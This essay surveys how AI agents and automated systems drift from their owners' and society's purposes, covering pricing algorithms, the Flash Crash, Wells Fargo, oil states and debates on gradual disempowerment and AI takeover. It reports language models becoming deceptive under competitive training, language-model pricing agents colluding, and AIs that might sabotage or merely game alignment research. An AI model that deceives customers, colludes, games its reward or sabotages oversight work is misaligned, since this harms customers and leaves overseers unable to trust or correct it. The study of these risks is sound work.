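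The buying agents kept their goal but pursued it badly. In a real market, their mistakes would change what businesses produce. If a restaurant wins more orders by answering a second sooner than by cooking better food, it will spend its money on faster software. Customers would still do all the buying, but production would respond less to what they like. Developers can probably train agents to compare more offers, and customers have a reason to choose such agents if they can tell the difference.

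In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou investigated what happens when competition shapes the agents themselves. They trained two small language models on the choices of simulated audiences, so that the models learned which sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts people preferred. The training worked, but it also made the models less honest:

- In sales, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
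- In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Dishonesty increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The percentages are relative, so the last result means disinformation nearly tripled, possibly from a low level. AI models played the audiences, and real customers may punish lies more, especially if they buy from the same seller again. However, the training method is close to normal business practice. A company that tries twenty versions of a sales agent and keeps the one that sells most is also selecting for whatever makes people buy, which may include exaggeration that its managers never learn about.

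### People owned everything in these trials

Claudius was told in its instructions that it owned its vending machine, but Anthropic and Andon Labs owned all the profits and could close the shop whenever they liked. The same was true of every other agent in these trials, so the trials can't show whether AI systems would accumulate wealth or outbid people for land. A score based on the bank balance would also count anything an agent withheld from its owners as an ordinary loss.

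The real trials were also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales. If agents caused an average of one serious problem per $100,000 of sales, the chance of seeing one by then would have been only about 13%. At that rate, a large supermarket chain run by such agents would have many serious problems a day.

Many of Claudius's customers worked at an AI company and tried to trick it for fun, which made its job harder than it would be in a normal business. But they also made the job easier by telling it about the onion law and putting the right chief executive back in charge. A company that had dismissed most of its staff would have fewer people to notice such mistakes.

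Failures in different shops may also happen together. Suppose a thousand food shops run on AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten shops are closed on a typical day, and their customers can go to another shop. If the shops all use the same model and the same events make them all fail, all thousand close about one day in a hundred and stay open the rest of the time. The average number of closed shops is the same, but in the second case the whole town sometimes has nowhere to buy food. Anthropic raised the possibility of joint failures after Claudius claimed to be wearing a blazer, because agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, but a trial with one shop can't measure how likely this is.

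Arike and colleagues tested only goals that agents received in their prompts, as did nearly all the other trials. An agent might also have picked up an unintended goal in training. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits how much harm a deceptive agent could do. Developers are removing that limit as they build agents that can run a business for a year. The same persistence would help an agent pursue a hidden goal or resist an owner who had changed her mind.

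## How automated systems and human organisations have departed from their purposes

Software was setting prices, trading shares and ranking news long before AI agents ran shops, and on a much larger scale. Human organisations provide an even longer record. Some of these systems pursued a bad proxy for their purpose. Others did their individual jobs properly but caused harm when they reacted to each other. A few organisations changed their goals.

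### Pricing algorithms

Competition normally keeps prices down because a seller who charges less wins customers. Prices can stay high, however, if each seller expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 at a low one, while a station that undercuts the other earns 16 a day until the other responds. If the rival responds after one day and both then charge the low price for five days, the undercutter earns 46 over the six days instead of the 60 it would have earned by keeping its price high. If the rival takes a week to respond and low prices again last five days, the undercutter earns 142 over twelve days instead of 120. Quick reactions therefore help keep prices high, and software reacts faster than people.

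Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would learn to collude on their own. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of values, one for each price a seller could charge after each combination of last round's prices. After each round, the algorithm moves the value of the price it chose a little towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of its best next move. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest values. The sellers couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

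In the main experiments, which paired two sellers, the pricing algorithms made 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competing sellers. Most of this extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices or made them give much less weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment probably kept prices up. But with typical settings the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle into stable behaviour, which would take about 97 years if a shop changed its prices every hour.

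Real pricing software learns from past data. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so the researchers looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station adjusted its prices and how it reacted to rivals, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand as a sign that headquarters was encouraging the software, whatever the local conditions.

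*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarises a study they co-wrote, reports that adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by about 15% on average. Stations without local competitors gained nothing, which suggests that better demand forecasting alone doesn't explain the increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. These stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match an increase.

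Each station's software did what its owner wanted, so the harm came from how the programs interacted, not from a change in their goals. Drivers paid higher prices as a result. Competition law offers them little help because it mostly forbids agreements between companies, and two algorithms can learn to avoid a price war without an agreement. The researchers could find the effect only because Germany makes stations publish their prices almost immediately, a rule that also lets the software track every rival's prices.

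### Language models that set prices

Language models can keep prices high without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two sellers run by GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the instructions only added further emphasis on profit, the sellers earned almost as much as a monopoly would. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting brings extra sales, but still above the competitive level.

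To find the reason, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged more. The main result also held with GPT-5.2. An honest shopkeeper might not learn this by asking the model, since GPT-4 told the researchers it would not lead a seller into collusion.

Other experiments suggest that the high prices are fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 and found prices 22% above the competitive level when two identical, patient sellers faced each other. The figure fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. It rose to 36% with three patient sellers, but was only 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one didn't help customers, because the smaller one followed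 the larger one's lead.

Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high even when sellers used different algorithms, so it is unclear how much a variety of algorithms protects customers. The answer may depend on details that regulators might not think to check. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where customers always choose the cheapest seller. They found that AI agents kept prices high if they saw every past price and set a new one each round. Competition lowered prices when the agents instead saw a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for many rounds at a time. A company might choose the second arrangement just because it needs fewer calls to the model.

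All three studies are simulations. Keppo and colleagues note that companies began using language models to set prices too recently for researchers to measure the effect in real markets. Language models do remove one obstacle, since any shop can now rent one whose training data already covers price wars.

### A rule that may have backfired

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. Stations had been changing prices more than 20 times a day, and the government wanted prices that drivers could follow. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Margins on petrol rose by five to six cents a litre, but there was no clear effect on diesel. One possible reason for the rise is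 that a fixed hour for increases makes rivals more predictable, so stations can more easily keep prices high without an agreement.

The evidence is weak because the rule applied to every station at once, leaving none for comparison, and because a war in Iran was disrupting fuel markets at the time. The effect also faded during the two weeks. But Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's own first review also found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, although prices now changed only six or seven times a day. According to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*, the federal cartel office recorded many departures from the rule. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026) reports that by September opposition was growing and the chamber representing Germany's states was due to discuss the rule.

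The rule, which wasn't aimed specifically at algorithms, shows how hard it can be to correct a harmful interaction from outside, even in a market where the government can see nearly every price.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb, which usually works because heavy trading means many buyers.

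That day, high trading volume did not reflect real demand. According to the official report by two American regulators, high-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and then quickly passed them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so the program, which set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, sold faster. Under that rule, a rise from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute would increase the program's sales in the next minute from 1,800 to 5,400.

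The fall spread to individual shares, and at one point the main American share index was down about 9% on the day. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The causes are still disputed. The futures exchange denied that the fund manager's order was to blame, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

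An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed. No person could have judged the situation in that time, so the immediate response depended on a machine that people had designed and installed in advance. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades, and regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

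### Zillow's house-buying program

The property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018 to renovate lightly and resell, relying on an algorithm to predict resale prices. In November 2021, it announced that it would close the home-buying business and dismiss about a quarter of its staff. In just three months, it had bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and written down the value of its houses by $304 million. The business lost about $881 million over the year.

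A company that buys houses can lose money even if its price predictions are right on average. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. Owners who know what their houses are worth reject the low offers and accept the high ones, so the company overpays by 5% on every house it buys. House prices had also begun to rise more slowly than Zillow expected. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had raised offers to buy more homes and that some employees had warned about paying too much.

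Zillow came to treat the number of houses it bought as a proxy for success, and its algorithm estimated their resale prices poorly. But the company's goal never changed, and the people who sold their houses to it did rather well. The correction was quick because Zillow's owners bore most of the loss, which appeared in the company's accounts within months. If Zillow had been able to pass the losses to somebody else, it might have gone on buying.

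### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Engagement is easy to measure and earns advertising money. It is a good proxy for what users want if people mostly click on things they are glad to have seen.

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They showed about 800 users both the posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the latest political posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. The proxy therefore worked fairly well for most content but badly for political posts, which matter to other people too.

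Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility. But what users say they want is also a proxy for what they need, and ranking by it could show them more posts from their own side, because they tended to dislike posts from the other side.

Some people want to use social media less than they do. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their own phones and paid some of them to use social media less. They estimated in 2022 that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Leaving freed about an hour a day and made the users slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news.

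Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. But they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. Each student had a good reason to stay as long as the others did. A company that looked only at usage would have wrongly concluded that the students were very happy with the app.

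The effects of ranked feeds on politics are less clear. For three months around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. A company that dropped ranking would therefore lose business, and its users might be no less hostile after three months.

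Some corrections do little harm to a company's business. Facebook once counted an "angry" reaction as five times as valuable as a "like" when ranking posts. Its researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the weight to zero. According to internal documents reported by *The Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and used Facebook as much as before. Employees had warned about the problem years earlier. The public learned of it when one of them, Frances Haugen, gave documents to journalists and regulators.

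### Goal displacement in human organisations

Human organisations can drift from their purposes. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats. He argued that a large organisation needs full-time leaders, who come to control its money, newspapers and meetings and also depend on it for their living. They therefore avoid anything that might destroy the party, including the revolution it was founded to bring about. In 1914, when the German party had about a million members, its deputies voted to finance the war. This fits Michels' theory, though fear of Russia and the public mood also help to explain the vote.

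The sociologist Robert Merton described a smaller version of this problem in 1940. Officials learn to follow rules because the rules usually serve a purpose, but eventually they treat following the rules as the purpose. Merton called this displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown over the South Pole with an American expedition. The authorities refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. Such officials resemble the AI agents that kept making money after they were supposed to stop, except that officials also risk their careers if they break a rule.

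Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo believed that customers with several products were more loyal and more profitable, which was probably true. They made the number of products per customer a central measure of success, set a target of eight, and gave branch employees daily sales quotas. Many employees could not meet these quotas honestly, and some opened accounts and ordered credit cards for customers who had not asked for them.

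The bank eventually estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts opened between 2009 and 2016 may have been unauthorised. Most of them earned it nothing, and the initial refunds of fees came to only about $2.6 million. The number of products had stopped measuring loyalty, but managers kept demanding more. It also misled the bank's owners, because the bank reported it to investors as evidence of its strength.

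People inside the bank knew about the sales abuse. An investigation commissioned by its board found that internal reports of it had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for misconduct but kept the quotas that encouraged it. A manager in Los Angeles lost his job after reporting suspected fraud, and the government later ordered the bank to rehire him and pay him $5.4 million.

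Outsiders forced Wells Fargo to end its sales quotas. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on them in 2013, the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015, and in September 2016 the bank paid $185 million in fines and penalties and dropped the quotas within weeks. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size, a restriction that lasted until 2025. The bank paid another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations.

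The restraint that Kulveit and colleagues expect from human employees was weak at Wells Fargo. Refusing to go along did little, because the bank could replace employees who missed their quotas. Talking to journalists worked, but only after more than a decade. Depending on staff can even make things worse, since employees who need their wages will do things for an employer that they wouldn't do for themselves.

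A change of goal is not always harmful, because an organisation can change its goal and still answer to the people who fund it. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now known as the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. It financed Jonas Salk's vaccine, which trials showed to be effective in 1955. The charity could have closed, but in 1958 it turned to birth defects. It had a large staff, a network of volunteers and a famous name, and the wish to keep using them was surely part of the reason. But the charity needed new donations every year, and donors knew about the new purpose and could stop giving if they disliked it.

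### Corporations as goal-seekers

Some writers think corporations are already artificial agents with goals of their own. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that an organisation that uses people as cogs is a kind of machine. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI" and compared a corporation pursuing profit to a program that maximises one number.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose each of a company's three directors supports launching a product only if it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it's both. Ben thinks it's safe but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it's profitable but unsafe. If the board votes on each question separately, safety and profitability both pass by two votes to one, and the company launches the product. Two of the three directors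 oppose the launch, even though all three voted honestly.

Corporations are an imperfect comparison for AI because they rely on people, who work at human speed and can't be copied. Those people have families, and few would knowingly help make the planet uninhabitable. But human staff have not stopped every harmful business. Cigarette companies still found employees and willing customers decades after scientists had shown that smoking causes cancer. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, after decades of health warnings, taxes, lawsuits and bans. Customers reduced the damage, but they needed information that the companies had tried to discredit, and many were addicted by the time they got it.

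### Whether the economy already pursues growth

Some economists think the whole economy already has the wrong goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that it pursues growth over human wellbeing, and that AI built within it will probably do the same. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop treating a higher GDP as a goal. They reject the starting point of Kulveit and colleagues, who begin from a "fairly aligned" economy that AI might spoil.

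They give three reasons for doubting growth. Economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and growth in rich countries is slowing anyway. They add that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which are estimates of how much disturbance the Earth's climate, water, soils and other systems can safely take, but billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs.

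Their main remedy is "satisficing", which means securing enough of several things without maximising any of them. An AI system might have the task of getting everyone above a minimum in health, food and education while keeping pollution and resource use below a ceiling. They also favour legal caps on energy use, not-for-profit companies, and AI tools that help people instead of agents that act for them. Satisficing targets would be harder to push to a disastrous extreme than GDP. But they would still consist of indicators, and a system can meet a minimum for school attendance without teaching anybody to read.

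The usual reply is that people have gained a great deal while economies pursued growth. According to the United Nations, global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 in 2023. Deaths of children under five fell from 93 per thousand births in 1990 to 37 in 2023. By the World Bank's current measure, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from over 40% in 1990 to about 10%. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers also dispute that extra money stops mattering. They found that people with higher incomes report greater life satisfaction in both rich and poor countries, and they found no income level at which this stops.

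An economy indifferent to people would be unlikely to produce gains this large by chance. But the demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from vaccines, insecticides, better public health and similar measures. Growth also doesn't guarantee better health. American life expectancy fell slightly between 2014 and 2017 while the economy grew, partly because of deaths from opioids that companies had marketed aggressively.

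The gains also don't establish the economy's purpose, because Kulveit and colleagues would expect them from any economy whose firms still need people. O'Neill and colleagues are probably right that nothing built into the economy directs it towards wellbeing, but its record over the last 75 years is too good to call it misaligned in general. Its worst failures are in serving people who can't pay and in preventing harms that fall on nobody in particular, such as damage to the climate.

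### Who limited the damage

In these cases, owners acted quickly when they were losing money themselves. Zillow closed its house-buying business within months. The owners of German petrol stations had no reason to interfere with software that raised their margins, and Wells Fargo's owners had little reason to step in while the sales figures looked good.

Customers had less influence than one would expect in a market. A driver can't punish a station for high prices by going elsewhere if every nearby station charges them too. The students in Bursztyn's study stayed on an app they would have paid to see disappear. Most of Wells Fargo's customers lost little or nothing from the extra accounts, so they had little reason to look for them. Customers protect themselves best when they can see the harm and go elsewhere, and in most of these cases they couldn't do both.

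Staff seldom stopped harmful practices by refusing to work. They mattered more as witnesses, and at both Facebook and Wells Fargo, courts, regulators and journalists used what they revealed. Firms that depended on human labour still did harmful things for years, which counts against the simple claim that this dependence keeps institutions in line. But a company that needs thousands of people does find it difficult to keep secrets from outsiders. A firm run by AI agents might have no employee who could talk to a newspaper. It would have detailed records of what its agents did, and these could be better evidence than any employee's memory if someone outside the firm had the right to read them.

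Law did the most to limit harm in the worst cases, though usually late. It also depends on people, since voters, judges and officials have to care about the harm. None of these cases shows whether a government would keep restraining firms if it no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

Seven or eight cases can't show how often such failures happen, because people write about failures far more than about successes. Suppose 10,000 companies use forecasting software, ten of them lose a fortune, and newspapers report only on those ten. A reader would know of ten disasters and no successes, although the software failed at only one company in a thousand. American markets have opened on about 4,000 days since the Flash Crash, and on nearly all of them automated traders caused nothing like it.

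The studies of petrol stations and social media are better evidence on this point, because the researchers chose a whole market or a group of users before they knew the result. They found moderate harms, limited to certain conditions. Margins were higher where every station in a small market had the software, and posts were angrier mainly in politics. But harm can go unrecorded. German drivers had been paying the higher margins for years before researchers measured them, and in a country that didn't collect petrol prices, people might never have found out.

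## Whether people would notice the drift and be able to correct it

If a whole economy gradually stopped serving human needs, the signs would build up over years and be larger than a petrol price a few cents too high, which drivers may never notice. Tom Davidson considers this a good reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment than about sudden catastrophes.

### Davidson's case for correction

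Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow drift would be easier to deal with than a takeover by AI systems or a coup by people who control them. In a takeover or coup, someone powerful would be working to make it happen, and the danger might become obvious only when it was too late. If a slow drift ever threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. People could also study it while it happened, with far more knowledge than anyone has now, and capable AI could help them respond, so Davidson thinks most of the work on it can wait.

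Only a few parties would have to cooperate. A handful of companies lead in AI, and the United States and China dominate among states, so Davidson puts the number of people in control at a few dozen. They deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate. Petrol stations can keep prices high for the same reason, but here the cooperation would benefit the public. Each leader could also ask a truthful AI adviser whether she would eventually lose power if the present course continued.

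The most distinctive version of the drift requires AI systems that are loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to serve people well. Davidson doubts this would last. If companies set a million AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, they would get 100 million years' worth of human thinking in a year. Fairly faithful AIs would make some progress, and the more faithful AIs they built would make more. If the AIs sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson also considers AIs that do neither and simply collect rewards for research that looks good. People would probably notice this, since such AIs wouldn't try to hide it. But the extra research helps only if someone can tell good alignment research from research that just looks good, and checking this takes a lot of resources.

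Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This guess assumes that people have solved alignment, and it leaves out somewhat misaligned AI that doesn't seek power, which Davidson finds more plausible. It is based on a couple of days' work.

### Warnings and bargains

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced a general audience to gradual disempowerment in October 2026, but a warning helps only if the right people act on it. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author agreed with Davidson that truthful AI advisers might be enough, then asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them.

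Davidson also describes how truthful advice could disappear. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and companies might stop selling models that are honest about where AI is leading. A minority would still want the truth, but other people would take the minority's warnings as attacks. Davidson doubts that this would go very far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Companies' employees would also want honest models.

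Customers have more reason to pay for honesty about some things than others. A factory owner will pay to know whether her roof is about to collapse. She has much less reason to pay for a forecast of who will control the world's wealth in 50 years, an outcome she can't change on her own. So honest advice about relative disempowerment may be scarcer than honest advice about threats to people's lives, as Davidson also thinks.

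Leaders who believed the warning would still need an agreement they could enforce. In Davidson's sketch of the opposing case, each country wants its own AI to search the other's training data and code for hidden instructions, but neither will let in an inspector that might pass on its secrets. Another critic pointed out that there is often no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose a joint slowdown would be worth 10 in total to two rivals. Almost any split leaves both better off than no deal, but the one that thinks it is ahead may insist on 8 while the other refuses anything below 5. Repeated dealings make an agreement easier to keep, but the rivals would still have to settle on a split.

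### How one weakened system weakens another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on one system to repair another. Voters can get the state to regulate companies, but companies can use their money to influence the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would have more money for lobbying and more reason to seek rules that let them replace people faster.

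A fix can also move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose wages disappear and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI companies. Households could buy food again, but they would depend on payments that the government could threaten to stop. Today, a government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue. With this system it would lose very little, because its revenue would no longer come from taxes on their work.

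Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty with culture. A state with the power to protect people from harmful AI propaganda also has power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes it more vulnerable to whatever has changed the voters' minds.

How much damage this does depends on how strongly the systems affect each other, which nobody has measured. Suppose a shock reduces people's economic influence by 10 points, and each point lost in either system removes half a point in the other. The losses settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each lost point removes 0.9 points in the other system, they settle at about 53 and 47. If it removes a full point or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

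Gains would spread in the same way, so Davidson asks why the three systems shouldn't keep each other on course, given that they serve people fairly well now. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI is useful to companies, governments and individuals for separate reasons, so all three systems would come under pressure at once. The argument depends on that pressure being strong from the start, because the links between the systems can make a decline much worse but don't explain why it begins.

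Money may also matter less in culture than elsewhere. A commenter on Davidson's notes suggested that even if groups friendly to humanity paid for only 1% of what AI systems write and film, that 1% could be as engaging as the rest, because very capable AI would make engaging work cheap to produce. People might then choose the work that supported their interests.

### What the probability estimates cover

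David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview recorded in August 2025 that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at about 70% to 80%. By doom, he meant a world that had lost almost everything he values. People might not literally be dead, but they might survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

Duvenaud's estimate of 70% to 80% covers more than a slow drift. In the future he considers most likely, humanity goes some way towards gradual disempowerment and then loses control much faster, because alignment fails or an AI system takes over. The estimate also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Duvenaud expects competition to replace people with beings that care about growth and little else. When Wiblin asked how the estimate would change if a lively world of competing intelligent beings counted as good,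 Duvenaud lowered it to 5% or 10%. So most of the 70% to 80% is the probability of a future that some people might welcome.

In 2024, Andrew Critch, who described the Production Web, estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand the Earth to AI and die out as a result. This estimate did not include other dangers from AI. Critch placed 40 of the 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

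Davidson's estimate doesn't directly contradict Duvenaud's, because Davidson assumes that people have solved alignment and Duvenaud doesn't. Someone could accept both by splitting a 75% chance of doom into 68% for misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power and 7% for disempowerment despite alignment. Duvenaud probably wouldn't split it that way, because he has argued that competition could push people aside even if every AI did exactly what its operator wanted. All three estimates are personal judgements rather than results from a model that anyone could check.

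### Whether states neglect people they don't need

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin. In his account, Western states educated their people and gave them rights because they needed productive workers and willing soldiers. A state without that need might come to see its citizens as a threat. If 30% or 40% of them had no job and plenty of time to block roads, Duvenaud expects the government would restrict protest to survive. People who all lived on a fixed public fund would also have reason to silence each other, since more for one group would mean less for the rest.

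In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) similarly argues that elites who no longer depended on other people's work would have no incentive to support a basic income and would want to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

Oil states are the closest thing to a test. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck, and estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points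 below its earlier trend after 30 years.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this effect in 2011. They argued that comparing countries confuses cause and effect, since a badly governed country may rely on oil because it never developed other industries. They instead followed countries over time, some of them from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals generally didn't make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm does appear in those data from about 1980, after governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. Markus Brückner and two colleagues found that exporting countries became more democratic after oil prices rose. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 review of 29 studies found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but it varied a lot between regions.

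These studies are about democracy, and an undemocratic government may still look after its people. People in Saudi Arabia and Oman live to nearly 80 on average, so it is hard to believe that most citizens there live in abject poverty, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) say in *Position*. Equatorial Guinea is a much better example of an oil state where most people are poor. Oil made it one of Africa's richest countries per person, yet a 2006 survey found about three quarters of its people in poverty. In Brazil, Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that towns with income from offshore oil reported much higher public spending, but that their residents' housing, schooling and health hardly improved.

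The small Gulf monarchies fit Duvenaud's account least well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are little more than a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. The citizens get generous public services and often a well-paid government job. The foreign workers get far less, even though the economy could not do without them. Being needed is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for being treated well.

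But rulers in the Gulf have other reasons to keep their citizens content. They share family and tribal ties with many of them, rely on some of them as soldiers and officials, and fear revolt. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and benefits. Carvalho also traces the welfare state to the fear of revolution after industrialisation. No oil state has had an automated police force, which would make that fear much weaker.

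Norway shows that a state can receive enormous oil income and remain democratic. It had been a stable democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969. The government later put its oil income into a fund worth roughly $2 trillion in 2025, more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and aims to spend only about 3% of it a year. However, the Norwegian state still depends on its people, most of whom work and pay high taxes. Norway is therefore better evidence that good institutions should be set up before the money arrives than of how a state would treat people whose work it didn't need.

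### Taxes on AI use

Taxes on AI could replace some of the revenue that governments would lose as wages shrank. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the tokens that models read and write. With a 10% tax, a company that charges a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too.

The proposal taxes only AI services that people buy for themselves and exempts those sold between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A person would pay the tax on a chatbot subscription, but not on shoes designed and sold by AI agents. Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion worth of tokens and 30% goes to final consumers. A 10% tax raises $3 billion, or 3% of sales. If sales grow to $1 trillion but the final consumers' share falls to 5%, the tax raises $5 billion, or only 0.5% of sales. The more machine firms traded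 with each other, the smaller the part of the economy the tax would reach. Irwin and colleagues designed it for a period when people are still the main consumers. They expect governments to need taxes on AI capital if AI systems become large consumers.

Companies could also underreport their tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose having cloud providers count the tokens, then falling back on typical usage rates for each kind of model, and, as a last resort, giving auditors access to the model. Only auditor access would work at present. A company that runs an open model on its own machines sells no tokens, so governments might need a register of advanced chips to find it. Small countries might not be free to introduce the tax, because the United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries as large as the European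 Union could resist such pressure.

### Ownership and its limits

A tax that pays for annual benefits leaves people dependent on the government's goodwill every year. Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give everyone capital, requiring them by law to keep it invested, and letting them spend only the return. This income then wouldn't depend on a yearly decision about redistribution, although courts would still have to protect the property.

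Someone with $100,000 invested at 5% would receive $5,000 a year, or $20,000 if AI raised returns to 20%. The extra income would reduce poverty but do less for people's influence. If they spent the whole return, their capital would stay the same while the rest of the economy grew. With growth of 10% a year, their share of all wealth would halve about every seven years. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest much of the return, so lawmakers would have to choose between higher living standards now and more influence for people later.

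Who holds the capital probably matters. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would give. They would have found it harder to take shares that residents held in their own names.

Other rules would limit what AI systems can own. A ban on AI property would stop an AI system from building up a fortune in its own name, but it wouldn't stop agents from cheating customers to raise profits or spending a company's money on computers the company doesn't need. The ban would also have to cover foundations and other entities without owners, for example by requiring a human beneficiary who can take the money out.

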